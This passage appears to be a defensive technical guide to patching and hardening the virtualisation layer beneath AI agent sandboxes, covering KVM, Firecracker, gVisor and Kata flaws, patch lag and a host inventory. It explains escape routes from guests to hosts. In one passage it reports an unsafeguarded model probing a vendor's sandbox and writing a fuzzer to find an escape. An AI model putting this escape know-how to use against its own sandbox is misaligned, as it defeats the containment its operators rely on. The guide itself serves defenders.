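# Patching and securing the virtualisation software beneath AI sandboxes

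## How virtual machines isolate untrusted code

A virtual machine, or guest, is a computer that exists in software. It boots its own operating system, but the host, a physical machine with its own operating system, supplies its processors, memory, disk and network card. Cloud companies have long used virtual machines to let unrelated customers share a server. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, often including a command line on which it runs programs it has just written. Operators put that command line inside a guest so that a faulty or hostile program can damage only the guest.

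Such an enclosure is called a sandbox, and a group of hosts that together run many sandboxes is a sandbox cluster. The separation depends on software, which has bugs. Code in a guest escapes if it uses one of these bugs to read, change or run things on the host. Much of the work of securing a cluster is knowing where such bugs could be and patching every host before someone uses them.

On a Linux host, two pieces of software run a guest. The hypervisor, KVM, lets guests share a processor and memory while keeping them apart. It is part of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. KVM relies on processor features such as Intel's VT-x, which let a guest's instructions run directly on the chip but confine them to that guest's memory. The virtual machine monitor, or VMM, is an ordinary host program that sets up one guest and imitates its devices. QEMU,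 the general-purpose VMM, can imitate more than 40 devices. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a much smaller VMM of the same name, which Amazon built for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. The version of Firecracker in the paper imitated a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. A virtual machine with so few imitated devices, built to start fast and expose little to attack, is called a microVM.

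The VMM controls KVM through a special file, /dev/kvm. According to Red Hat engineers, the VMM opens the file, uses KVM to create a virtual machine, and provides a region of its own memory, which the guest will see as physical memory. The VMM then makes a call that runs a virtual processor. The call returns only when the guest does something the processor cannot complete alone, and the result includes the reason.

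The literature uses "VMM" and "hypervisor" loosely. The Red Hat engineers sometimes call QEMU the hypervisor, and *From Hypervisor to Container*, a survey by Baviskar, R and Nath (2026), treats the two terms as synonyms. The difference matters for patching because KVM bugs are in the host's kernel, whereas VMM bugs are in one ordinary process.

### A packet's way out of a guest and back

When a program in a guest sends a network packet, it makes a system call, which is a request to a kernel for something a program cannot do by itself. The guest's own kernel handles the call, adds the network headers and gives the packet to the driver for its network card. The card is usually a device that follows virtio, an open specification for devices that exist only in virtual machines. The driver and device exchange data through a queue in memory that both guest and host can read and write. Everything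 before the queue happens inside the guest, and a bug there harms only the guest.

The driver places the packet in the transmit queue and then writes to a particular address, the doorbell. KVM has set up the processor to fault on that write, so the processor stops running guest code and jumps into KVM, in the host kernel. This jump is called a VM exit. KVM works out what the guest was doing and wakes the VMM. The VMM, which can read all of the guest's memory, finds the packet's location and length in the queue and makes a system call to pass the packet to a tap device, a virtual network interface with a program at one end and the host kernel at the other. According to Cloudflare's *Virtual networking 101*, the host then typically acts as a router and firewall and forwards the packet. KVM then lets the guest run again.

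A reply follows the same path in reverse. When it reaches the tap device, the host kernel wakes the VMM, which copies the packet into an empty buffer that the guest's driver had placed in the receive queue. The VMM then signals KVM to interrupt the guest. KVM forces an exit if the guest is running, delivers the interrupt and resumes the guest, and the driver collects the packet. According to engineers at Oracle, sending one packet and receiving one back on an untuned path takes two exits from the guest, two entries into it, and two switches from the host kernel to the VMM.

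To reduce that overhead, vhost moves the work on the queues out of the VMM and into a thread of the host kernel. Networking is faster because packets no longer pass through the VMM. However, the guest's data now goes straight to code with full control of the host, and Oracle lists the larger attack surface (the code an attacker can feed input to) among the drawbacks. A variant, vhost-user, gives the queues to a separate ordinary process. An operator can upgrade that process without rebooting the host, but the process needs access to all of the guest's memory.

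Anyone with root, the administrator's account, in the guest can replace the driver and write anything into the queue, including lengths and addresses that make no sense. Every component on the host that reads the queue therefore has to check its contents, and an escape usually starts with a component that fails to do so. Baviskar and colleagues classify escapes by whether they end in the VMM, on the host, or in another guest. They call escape the most severe threat in a cloud with many customers, since one success can endanger every virtual machine on the same host.

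An attacker who takes over the VMM controls a process on the host, so Firecracker comes with a companion program, the jailer, that limits what this process can do. Before the guest boots, the jailer confines the VMM to a nearly empty directory, hides the host's other processes and networks from it, drops its privileges, and installs a list of permitted system calls. The list had 24 entries in 2020. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted 55 in the Firecracker-based product they tested. The jailer does not help against a bug in KVM or vhost, because there the host kernel, which enforces the jailer's rules, is already handling the attacker's input.

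### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

Operators build sandboxes mainly with containers, gVisor or microVMs, so not every sandbox is a virtual machine. The useful way to compare them is by what separates the untrusted code from the host kernel.

Only the host kernel's own rules isolate a container. The program runs as a normal process on the host, and Linux features limit what it can see (namespaces), how much it can consume (cgroups) and which system calls it can make (seccomp). When it sends a packet, the host kernel's network code handles the request directly. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov asked each sandbox they tested for its kernel version, the container product returned exactly the host's version. Code in the container can therefore exploit any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger, unless a rule blocks it. Tightening the rules breaks some programs. Agache and colleagues cite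 a count in which a trivial Linux program needed 15 system calls and a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needed 224, and an agent that may install any package it likes is closer to the second figure.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between, in the form of an ordinary program. This program, the Sentry, intercepts each system call from the sandboxed code and answers it with its own implementation of Linux in the Go language, whose memory checks rule out a large class of bugs. The gVisor developers give a small example: when a sandboxed process asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own, and no request reaches the host. Reading from a pipe may lead the Sentry to make a host system call, but one it composes itself and never the caller's passed through. Seccomp and namespaces confine the Sentry in turn. The developers conclude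 that an attacker must break both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. The cost is compatibility: a Linux feature that nobody has rebuilt in the Sentry is missing from the sandbox.

A microVM puts a complete guest kernel and a VMM between untrusted code and the host, and KVM and the processor enforce the boundary. Unmodified Linux programs run because the guest kernel is real Linux. The guest kernel is a layer of protection against unprivileged programs, but Agache and colleagues treat it as untrusted so that the guest can have every kernel feature without changing their assumptions about an attacker. They rely on the hardware boundary, KVM, the VMM and the jailer.

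The gVisor developers describe virtual machines as the gold standard of isolation, although each one needs memory set aside in advance and must boot a second kernel. But gVisor's *Security Model* notes that a virtual machine's security depends on what the host kernel and the VMM expose to it, and that device code in the host kernel, including vhost, can be more complex than a simple system call. A microVM with many kernel-side devices and an unconfined VMM may lose much of its advantage. Neither gVisor nor a microVM by itself stops side-channel attacks, in which a program infers a neighbour's data from the neighbour's effects on a shared processor. Host kernel settings and hardware have to address those attacks.

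### What AI agents change

Amazon designed Firecracker to run arbitrary customer code, so the assumption that guests may be hostile predates AI agents. Agents make that assumption harder to relax, even for an organisation that trusts all its staff, because nobody reads most of the code before it runs. The gVisor developers describe coding agents as resolving dependencies, executing programs, reading the test results and debugging in a loop, so the sandbox also runs whatever packages the agent fetched. Root access makes this work easier, and operators often grant it. For its sandbox product, the cloud company Vercel (2026) assumes the worst case, in which an attacker has root inside the container, fully controls the guest kernel around it, and wants to reach the host or another customer.

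Agache and colleagues report that each Lambda server runs hundreds or thousands of microVMs, and calculate that a server with 1 TB of memory could hold 8,000 of the smallest functions. Agents that compile software need more memory, so fewer fit, but a cluster can still hold thousands of guests. The hosts commonly run identical kernels and VMMs, so an escape that works on one will probably work on the others.

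Some agents can also look for flaws themselves. In August 2026 Vercel reported that its chief technology officer had tested the company's own sandbox with an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that had no safeguards. The model did not escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine in which to try out its ideas, and wrote a fuzzer, a program that feeds malformed input to other software until something breaks. A human researcher would start with the same steps. This is one vendor's short account, from an announcement of a prize for escapes, and it does not name the model.

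Vercel points out that an agent can do damage outside its virtual machine without escaping, if it has a network path that the operator forgot. Vercel therefore filters its guests' traffic on the host, where code in the guest cannot switch the filter off.

The damage from an escape depends on who else is on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume a single operator who runs untrusted code, such as agent-written Python, on its own machines. An escape there exposes the operator's credentials, its other agents' work and whatever its hosts can reach. That could be severe, but the operator decides which secrets are in reach, and an outsider has to compromise the agent before reaching the host, for example through a poisoned package or a web page that the agent reads. An operator that serves many customers is in a worse position, since anyone who opens an account gets a guest beside other people's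 data. Side channels and attacks on the cluster management software become serious threats there, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave both out of their study. Vercel pays its highest reward, up to $50,000, for a flaw that lets an attacker read or modify another customer's data. Lambda's first design made the same distinction by separating one customer's functions only with containers in a shared virtual machine, but never putting different customers in the same virtual machine.

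### From the introduction of a flaw to a running fix

A flaw in any of this software, whether KVM, vhost, a VMM or the Sentry, normally goes through eight stages.

1. Introduced. A developer adds the faulty code and it goes out in a release. Every host that runs the release is vulnerable from then on, whether or not anyone knows.
2. Found. A researcher, a developer, a fuzzer or an attacker comes across it. Several people may find the same flaw independently.
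3. Reported. The finder tells the maintainers, usually in private. The parties may agree on an embargo, a period in which only those preparing the fix know of the flaw. An attacker skips this stage.
4. Fixed. The maintainers write and test a correction.
5. Published. The maintainers release the fix and describe the flaw, which receives a CVE, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same problem.
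6. Packaged. A Linux distribution or a sandbox vendor builds the fix into what operators actually install. Distributions mostly keep older versions in service, so they copy the fix back into them, which is a backport. A vendor may hold a component at a fixed version, a pin, and its customers get nothing until someone changes the pin.
7. Installed. The corrected file is on the host's disk.
8. Running. The host is executing the corrected code.

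Patch lag is the time from publication to the moment the fixed code is running on a given host. It breaks down into waits that different people control:

patch lag = (packaged − published) + (installed − packaged) + (running − installed)

The distribution or vendor mostly determines the first term, and the operator the other two. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the first term was decisive across five AI sandbox products. When finders and maintainers had handled a flaw together, the upstream fix was ready at about the time of publication, and products differed because of how each vendor managed its pins.

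A new kernel on the host's disk takes effect only when the host reboots, unless the operator uses live patching, which replaces code in a running kernel. A new VMM protects only the guests that start after it is installed, because each guest already running has its own VMM process with the old code in memory. Agache and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Lambda kept no guest environment longer than 12 hours, which also limits how long an outdated VMM process can run. If an agent's sandbox stays open for weeks, its outdated VMM process can keep running for weeks too.

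The stages do not always come in this order. An attacker may use a flaw before any maintainer knows about it, or someone may publish the flaw before a fix exists. When the flaw is published before the fix, patch lag has to be measured from the flaw's publication, since hosts are exposed to everyone from that day. A fix can also appear in a project's public source code before any advisory, and a careful reader of the changes may then work out the flaw. Patch lag never includes the time before publication, which can be years. During that time, the only protection is whatever else stands between the guest and the rest of the host.

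Each host in a cluster has its own patch delay, so the average delay can hide a host that missed the update. Amazon addressed this at Lambda by replacing each host's whole system image instead of updating packages in place, then auditing the fleet to confirm that the patch had reached every host.

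## What a hostile guest can reach on its host

KVM, the VMM, the host's network code and other host software all process data that a guest wrote. An operator who keeps a list of these components can check each new advisory against it. Each entry should give what the guest controls, what the host does with it, and how much privilege the code has on the host. Privilege matters more than the number of flaws on record. *Где остановится атака* (CNews, 2026), a Russian article on virtualisation flaws, argues that counting CVEs is a poor guide to risk, because every mature hypervisor has some, and one may only crash a server while another gives the attacker the host.

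The list should also record where an attack has to start. Baviskar and colleagues cite an analysis of 185 vulnerability reports in which 86.5% of attacks on rented cloud infrastructure came from inside a virtual machine. But to exploit some of the flaws that sandbox projects fixed in 2026, an attacker needs an account on the host or control over the request that creates a sandbox.

### Devices that the VMM imitates

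Besides the queues, an imitated device has registers, a small set of fixed addresses that the guest's driver writes to to configure the device. Root in the guest controls the values, order and timing of these writes. The VMM has to interpret each write as the real device would and keep track of the device's state. Baviskar and colleagues survey one line of research that sorts the resulting mistakes into errors in the virtual hardware's logic, errors in managing a device's state, and errors about whether a resource is available.

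QEMU's emulated Cirrus graphics card and NE2000 network card both had bugs that let a guest write past the end of a block of the VMM's memory, and the survey lists both as real escapes. Both cards date from the 1980s and 1990s, and hardly any guest needs them today. Fuzzers have found many more such flaws. V-SHUTTLE gives its test requests the layered structure that a device expects, so it reaches deeper into the device code than random input would. It found 35 previously unknown flaws in QEMU and VirtualBox, 17 of which received CVEs. Firecracker's device code also had a flaw in 2026, CVE-2026-5747.

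A guest can generally attack only the devices attached to it, so the inventory should list those rather than every device the VMM can emulate.

### KVM and the Januscape flaw

Besides waking the VMM, KVM resolves memory faults, emulates the interrupt controller and handles attempts to change processor settings. A root user in the guest can trigger all of these operations at will, and the jailer cannot contain a flaw in any of them.

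Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) is a flaw in how KVM translates memory addresses. Programs use virtual addresses, and page tables translate them into physical ones. A guest needs two translations. Its own page tables translate virtual addresses into what the guest sees as physical addresses, and KVM's tables translate those into the host's real physical addresses. Current processors do both in hardware, a feature that Intel calls EPT and AMD calls NPT. On older processors, KVM had to merge the guest's tables and its own into one set, the shadow page tables, and update it whenever the guest changed its tables. KVM still includes the code that did this, called the shadow MMU.

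Nested virtualisation, in which a guest runs virtual machines of its own, brings the shadow MMU back into use. Memory addresses in the inner machine need three translations, but the hardware can do only two, so KVM again has to merge two of them into one. One input to the merge is a set of tables that the outer guest wrote and can change at any time.

Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, found a flaw in how KVM reuses its tracking pages. Before making a new tracking page, KVM looks for an existing one to reuse, and it matched pages by address without checking their type (The Hacker News, 2026). Two pages of different types can share an address, and when KVM picked the wrong one, its records of which page belonged where became inconsistent. Usually the host kernel detects this and halts, which takes down every guest on the machine. More rarely, the kernel has already reused the freed page by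 the time KVM cleans up, and KVM then writes a value into memory it no longer owns. The attacker controls where the value is written but not the value itself.

Kim published a program that crashes the host after seconds to minutes of trying. He says that a second program, which he has withheld, uses the same bug to run code as root on the host, and that he submitted the exploit to kvmCTF, Google's reward programme for KVM flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* lists an escape as a potential result. The crash is certain, but the claim of root access rests on Kim's account. Red Hat rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 and cve.org, the public CVE register, rates it at 8.8. The ratings differ only in how hard they assume the attack is to carry out.

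A guest can exploit Januscape only if its host has an Intel or AMD processor, nested virtualisation is enabled for the guest, and the attacker has root in the guest. According to Arnold's (2026) article for Ubuntu users, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, the attacker must specifically be able to load a kernel module or supply a new kernel. Operators of AI sandboxes often grant root, so their exposure usually depends only on whether nested virtualisation is enabled. The attack does not involve the VMM, so using Firecracker instead of QEMU does not protect the host.

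Some operators rent virtual machines from a cloud provider and run their microVMs inside them. The vulnerable code is then in the provider's kernel, which the operator cannot patch. The most likely attacker is another customer with root in a rented machine on the same hardware. Arnold warns that customers of a KVM-based provider that offers nested virtualisation may be open to such an attack.

Local users can also exploit the flaw on some systems. According to Kim, Red Hat Enterprise Linux lets every user write to /dev/kvm, so anyone with an ordinary account could start a virtual machine and use the bug to become root, even on a server that normally runs no guests. On Ubuntu, only root and members of one group can write to the file by default. Arnold adds that unprivileged containers cannot start virtual machines of this kind, but privileged ones sometimes can.

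The faulty code entered Linux in August 2010. The maintainers merged the fix, a single added check by Paolo Bonzini, on 19 June 2026 and released it for seven kernel series on 4 July. Kim's findings became public on 6 July. Five days later, Arnold still listed the fix as pending for every Ubuntu release from 14.04 to 26.04. An untrusted guest cannot reach this bug if nested virtualisation is off on the host. The setting appears in a parameter file of the host's KVM module, where 0 or N means off.

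### Why rarely used code keeps old flaws

The bug remained for sixteen years in software that many companies depend on. SC Media quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who explains that most deployments use the hardware's own translation and skip the shadow MMU, so the code received minimal review. Normal workloads reveal bugs only in the code they run, but a hostile guest can choose to run the shadow MMU code. How much a feature is used therefore indicates how well others have tested it, but not how exposed a host is.

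Lack of review cannot be the whole explanation, because developers did work on this code. *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (Roy, 2026), published in March, describes another memory error in KVM's shadow paging, which Alexander Bulekov and Fred Griffoul of Amazon found by fuzzing. The error requires nested virtualisation or shadow paging on an x86 host. It corrupts host kernel memory and can crash the host. A change in kernel 5.13, released in 2021, introduced it. Somebody presumably reviewed that change, but few systems then exercised the code under hostile conditions.

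The Hacker News mentions a further flaw in the same code, CVE-2026-46113, fixed in May. Roy's announcement gave no CVE number, but the patch for that bug came out on 29 March, so the two are probably different bugs. If so, the shadow MMU had three memory errors in about four months. That may reflect where researchers were looking as much as the quality of the code. Once one person finds a flaw in a neglected area, others search there, and Google's reward of up to $250,000 for a full escape gave them an incentive. Krell expects that over the next 12 to 18 months, automated analysis with AI will uncover more flaws that are 10 to 15 years old. That is a commentator's forecast, but the Amazon find shows that automated testing can already find flaws in this code.

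Arm servers do not have the Januscape bug, but in June 2026 Kim published ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), a timing error in KVM's emulation of the Arm interrupt controller. The Hacker News describes it as the first public demonstration of an escape from a KVM guest on Arm. An operator with both kinds of server needs separate KVM entries for them.

### Host kernel code outside the hypervisor

KVM runs in the host kernel alongside the scheduler, network code and file systems, all with the same privileges. A guest's packets and disk requests pass through several of these parts. The guest chooses the contents of each packet that the host filters and forwards, and virtio lets it attach instructions for the host to finish some of the packet's processing.

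An operator who follows only the advisories for Firecracker and KVM will miss flaws in the host's network code. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that a researcher used one such flaw, PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), to escape a Firecracker microVM in a laboratory in October 2026. Vhost belongs in the same part of the list if the operator has enabled it.

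Disks are less dangerous as long as the host only stores the guest's blocks in a file and doesn't interpret them. But if a program on the host mounts the guest's disk, for example to collect files that an agent produced, the host's file system code has to parse structures that the guest could have written to trigger bugs in it. Copying the files out through the guest's network connection avoids this, although the receiving program still has to handle hostile input.

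### Helper programs on the host

Smaller programs on the host prepare each guest, confine it or supply it with files. The guest can send data to only some of them, and an advisory may not make clear which ones.

CVE-2026-1386, a flaw in Firecracker's jailer, could in certain circumstances let a user overwrite arbitrary files on the host. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), the attack requires access to the host and to the jailer's folder, so it does not start from the guest. The flaw affects versions up to 1.13.1 and version 1.14.0, and AWS fixed it in 1.13.2 and 1.14.1. AWS's own services were not vulnerable because they already restricted that access, and it advises anyone who cannot upgrade to limit the folder to trusted users. The flaw is a low priority on a host where only the sandbox service has an account. It matters more where staff, build tools or monitoring software also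 have accounts, because an attacker could start from a stolen one.

A host program that the guest can talk to is much more dangerous if it runs with full privileges. The open-source project Kata Containers runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines to give them a hardware boundary. It can start a host program called virtiofsd to share files with the guest. Bombo (2026), in *CVE-2026-47243*, announced on the project's behalf that one version of Kata ran virtiofsd as root with its sandbox and system-call filter both switched off. An attacker with root in the guest could send requests straight to virtiofsd and make it create root-owned links in sensitive places on the host. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package* classes this as an escape from guest root to host root and reports that it was confirmed with both QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor. Kata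 3.31.0 fixes the flaw.

GitLab's collection also has a Kata flaw from 2026 that an attacker could use before any guest was running. Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers across many machines, creates groups of containers from files that users write. Kata's default configuration let the writer of such a file pass options to virtiofsd, including ones that would make it give the guest the host's entire file system. Nobody hostile can do this in a cluster where only the operator writes these files. But some AI products let customers, or the agents themselves, choose settings for the sandboxes they request, and those requests are as untrusted as the code that runs later.

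### Container software inside the guest

Kata also runs a management program inside the guest, the kata-agent, which starts containers on instructions from Kata's runtime on the host. This creates two boundaries, one between the container and the guest and another between the guest and the host. A flaw in the first can be mistaken for an escape to the host, although by itself it only lets a container reach the guest.

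CVE-2026-24834 is a flaw in Kata with a severity score of 9.4. According to the project's description in *CVE-2026-24834 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a user in a container could modify the file system of the surrounding microVM and gain root there when Kata ran with Cloud Hypervisor. The project currently understands that neither the host nor other guests were at risk, except possibly on Arm machines with QEMU, where a guest's write might reach the image file on the host. Edera, which sells a competing product, presents the flaw more broadly in *CVE-2026-24834* as a failure caused by trusting the guest, but agrees that the attacker could not reach the host or neighbouring guests. Kata 3.27.0 fixed the flaw.

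Kata mapped the guest's system image directly into guest memory for speed and wrongly trusted the guest kernel to keep it read-only. Edera argues that any shortcut that lets reads and writes bypass the hypervisor moves enforcement to a component the attacker may control. Edera has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning holds, and operators can apply it by checking whether the guest or the host enforces each rule.

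An attacker also needs guest root to exploit Januscape and the virtiofsd flaw. An operator who denies the agent root as a precaution loses that protection if a bug like CVE-2026-24834 lets the agent regain root. Such a bug is therefore worth patching soon, even though it does not reach the host by itself.

In 2020, Kata had a flaw caused by misplaced trust on the host side. Tenable says CVE-2020-2026 let a guest that was compromised before a container was created trick the Kata runtime into mounting the container's file system at any path on the host, possibly leading to code execution there. The same versions had a flaw similar to the 2026 one. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Runtime package*, a container could access the device that held the guest's root file system, run code in the guest and impersonate the kata-agent. Together, the two flaws could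 let an attacker get from a container to the host.

The host also takes container images as input. NVD's *CVE-2026-24054 Detail* describes a flaw in which a malformed image, or one with no layers, led Kata's runtime to attach one of the host's disk devices to the guest, which could damage the host's file system. An agent that builds and runs its own images can supply such an image by accident.

Most products for running agents, even those that don't use Kata, have a small guest program similar to the kata-agent that runs commands and returns their output to a service on the host. The vendor or operator often writes both the program and the service. In that case no outside project publishes advisories about them, and only the people who wrote the service can check that it treats every reply as hostile.

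### The processor

A guest's instructions run on the host's own processor, so they leave traces in hardware that the host also uses. A processor predicts where a program will branch next and runs ahead on that prediction. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the memory it touched stays in the cache, and careful timing can reveal which memory that was. In Spectre attacks, an attacker trains the branch predictor so that the processor mispredicts another program's branches and exposes that program's data.

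Linux already protected the kernel, including KVM, against this. In September 2025 Jean-Claude Graf, Sandro Rüegge, Ali Hajiabadi and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich published VMScape (CVE-2025-40300), an attack in which a guest trains the predictor and then reads the VMM's memory. Ubuntu's *VMSCAPE* (2025) explains that the protections did not cover the VMM, because it is an ordinary program outside the kernel. According to the researchers' summary, quoted on the security mailing list of Openwall (2025), the attack affects every generation of AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5, and recent Intel processors separate guest and host better.

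Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, a news article, gives a leak rate of 32 bytes a second from a QEMU process. At that rate a guest needs about nine hours to read one megabyte, but only a second to read a 32-byte key once it knows where the key is. Secrets in the VMM process, such as the key to an encrypted disk, are therefore more useful to an attacker than its bulk data. A sandbox that runs for ten minutes also gives an attacker much less time than one that runs for weeks.

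The Linux fix clears the branch predictor after a guest exits and before the VMM runs again. Many older processors gained the clearing operation only through a microcode update, in which the manufacturer revises the chip's internal instructions, so an operator has to keep both microcode and kernel current. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* notes that the operation works on all affected Intel processors but that some families have alternatives that may be faster. Linux Adictos puts the typical slowdown at about 1%. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* warns that workloads that switch often between the hypervisor and ordinary programs slow down the most. A guest with heavy network or disk traffic causes such a switch whenever the VMM handles its queues. Moving the queues to vhost would reduce the slowdown but add an entry to the inventory.

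### Attacks outside the laboratory

Januscape, ITScape, PwnEscape and VMScape are all demonstrations by researchers. The best public record of attacks by criminals and governments is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists flaws that attackers have used and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them.

The clearest hypervisor cases involve VMware's ESXi, which companies install directly on servers. In March 2025 VMware's owner, Broadcom, fixed three ESXi flaws (CVE-2025-22224, CVE-2025-22225 and CVE-2025-22226) and said it had information suggesting attackers had already used them. One let an administrator in a guest run code in that guest's VMM process on the host, and another let an attacker move from that process into the ESXi kernel. The two steps correspond to escaping from Firecracker and then getting past the jailer, so attackers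 do build chains like this.

Most VMware entries are for other kinds of flaw. According to Computer Crime Research Center's *CISA Warns Ransomware Gangs Are Now Exploiting Critical VMware vCenter Flaw*, CISA has marked 26 VMware flaws as exploited in five years, and nine of them were later used in ransomware campaigns. The flaw in that title is in vCenter, which manages many ESXi hosts, and attackers reach it over the network without any guest. Management software for a sandbox cluster would also give an attacker control of many hosts, and a guest can attack it directly if the operator has left a network path open.

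CVE-2026-41709 is a logging weakness in VMware ESX. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that Warp Panda, a group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China, used it to hide its activity. CrowdStrike dates the latest such intrusion to early 2026, Broadcom published the fix in July, and CISA listed the flaw on 28 October. CISA's list can therefore lag many months behind the attacks, and an intruder who suppresses the logs delays it further.

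The sources on Januscape contain no comparable public evidence for KVM escapes. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* of July 2026 reports a public demonstration but no known use by attackers. This is only weak reassurance. Ransomware groups concentrate on ESXi because companies run their own servers on it, whereas many KVM hosts belong to cloud providers, who may disclose little about attacks they see. The public exploit for Januscape also came out after the kernel fix but before many distributions had packaged it.

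Attackers use ordinary Linux kernel flaws. *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CISA's additions of 26 August 2026 covered Linux and Red Hat products. In October CISA added Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), which lets a local user become root. Help Net Security reports that an attacker combined Fragnesia with flaws in the programming language PHP to take over 25 firewalls. Plain containers share the host's kernel, so many flaws of this kind could let an attacker escape from a container to the host.

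### A filled-in inventory for one Firecracker host

The example host, as of 1 November 2026, is an AMD Zen 4 server. It runs Linux 6.12.95, released on 4 July, and Firecracker 1.14.1 with the jailer. Each agent has root in its own microVM and reaches the network through a tap device. Vhost and nested virtualisation are off, and only the operator's service has an account on the machine.

| Part of the host | What an attacker controls | Power of the code | Example flaw | State on this host |
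|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's network card, disk, serial port and keyboard controller | Register writes and queue contents, from the guest | Process confined by the jailer | CVE-2026-5747 | To check against the advisory |
| KVM | Anything that causes an exit, from the guest | Host kernel | Januscape | Fixed in this kernel; nested virtualisation is also off |
| Tap device, routing and firewall | Packets and the instructions attached to them, from the guest | Host kernel | PwnEscape | Open: the kernel is older than the fix |
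| Files behind the guests' disks | Disk contents, from the guest | Host kernel | None recorded | Acceptable while no host program mounts them |
| Jailer | Its folder, from an account on the host | Privileged at start | CVE-2026-1386 | Fixed; folder permissions to check |
| Service that sends commands to the agent in the guest | Output, file names and error messages, from the guest | Ordinary account | CVE-2020-2026 (the Kata equivalent) | Own code: needs a review |
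| Image builder and sandbox requests | Images and settings, from whoever requests a sandbox | Ordinary account | CVE-2026-24054 (the Kata equivalent) | Own code: needs a review |
| Processor | Branch predictor, from the guest | Hardware shared with the VMM | VMScape | Fixed in the kernel; microcode version to check |

The operator of this host patched promptly for Januscape but is still exposed through the network code. Rebooting once into a newer kernel would fix that and also update the KVM and disk code. Firecracker and its jailer are released together, so one upgrade covers both. The operator's own code, which has two entries in the table, has no upstream project to supply fixes, so those entries will not change until somebody reviews the code. The table goes out of date when the operator attaches another device, turns on vhost or installs a helper, so the operator should update it in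 the same step as the configuration.

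## Choosing and trimming the virtualisation software

An operator determines much of a cluster's exposure to attack while building it, before any advisory arrives. The first choice is the engine, the software that isolates guests: KVM with a VMM, gVisor's Sentry, or a program that starts containers. The operator then chooses settings that rarely change, such as whether guests may run their own virtual machines. Most of these settings put some host code out of a guest's reach or limit what a compromised process can do, and each has a drawback.

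### Five products on one host

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed five AI sandbox products on one physical server running Ubuntu 24.04 and started every sandbox with its default settings. Three of the products run microVMs: E2B uses Firecracker, arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor, and microsandbox uses libkrun, a library for building small virtual machines into other programs. The other two are gVisor and Daytona. Daytona runs containers through runc, the program Docker uses to start them. The results date from May 2026 and apply to an operator with no outside customers.

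| Product | Engine | System calls allowed to the host process | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Engine's CVEs, May 2024 to May 2026 | Public fuzzing of the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker | 55 | 7 | 2 | None |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | Filtered, number unknown | 12 | 2 | Fuzzers written but not run |
| microsandbox | libkrun | No filter | 11 | 0 | None |
| gVisor | Sentry | 84 | 5 | 3 | Continuous |
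| Daytona | runc | No filter | 11 | 4 | Two narrow fuzzers |

The system call column shows how much of the host kernel an attacker could still use after taking over the process on the host. Firecracker made 13 different calls both when the sandbox printed a line of text and when it loaded Python's data libraries. The Sentry made 33 in the first test and 41 in the second.

For the next column, Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried from inside each sandbox to use 14 kernel features that past exploits relied on. Examples are BPF, which lets a program load small programs into the kernel, and io_uring, a fast queue for disk and network requests. The totals are hard to compare across engines. Daytona and microsandbox both scored 11, but the host kernel handles the requests in Daytona, while the guest's own kernel handles most of them in microsandbox. The same exploit could therefore give an attacker control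 of the host in Daytona but only of the guest in microsandbox.

The two researchers also ran 28 probes for details of the host that a sandbox should not see. E2B and microsandbox revealed none, arrakis one, gVisor two and Daytona ten. Daytona's ten included the host's kernel version and microcode revision. An attacker can use these to work out which fixes the host lacks.

The CVEs also differ in kind. All four of runc's were escapes. None of gVisor's three were escapes. Two leaked information about the host, and the third affected only the sandbox. Firecracker's two were the jailer flaw and CVE-2026-5747, which lets a guest write outside the intended part of the VMM's memory. Nobody had published a full escape using either. Of Cloud Hypervisor's two, one leaked host data, and the other was a memory error in the disk device (CVE-2026-45782) that, according to the project's advisory, an attacker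 could turn into a full escape.

Over the same 24 months, the Linux kernel received about 3,500 CVEs, while the five engines together received 11. Many of the kernel CVEs must concern drivers and features that a sandbox host never uses, so the ratio does not measure relative danger. But all five engines depend on a Linux host kernel, so operators still need to keep that kernel current whichever engine they choose.

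Northflank, which sells a platform for running such workloads, considers the choice between Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor unimportant for security in most cases. The study gives this view some support, since the biggest differences between E2B and arrakis came from how each product configured its engine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. On resistance to escape, only gVisor met their standard without reservations, because it had no escape flaws in the period and has continuous fuzzing. However, some programs, such as those that need io_uring, get an error under gVisor. An operator whose agents mostly run ordinary Python can probably accept that. Agents that install arbitrary Linux software are better served by a microVM. Overhead is rarely a reason to use containers instead, since Agache and colleagues measured under 5 MB of extra memory per Firecracker guest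 and a start-up time under 125 milliseconds.

### Why zero CVEs can mean that nobody looked

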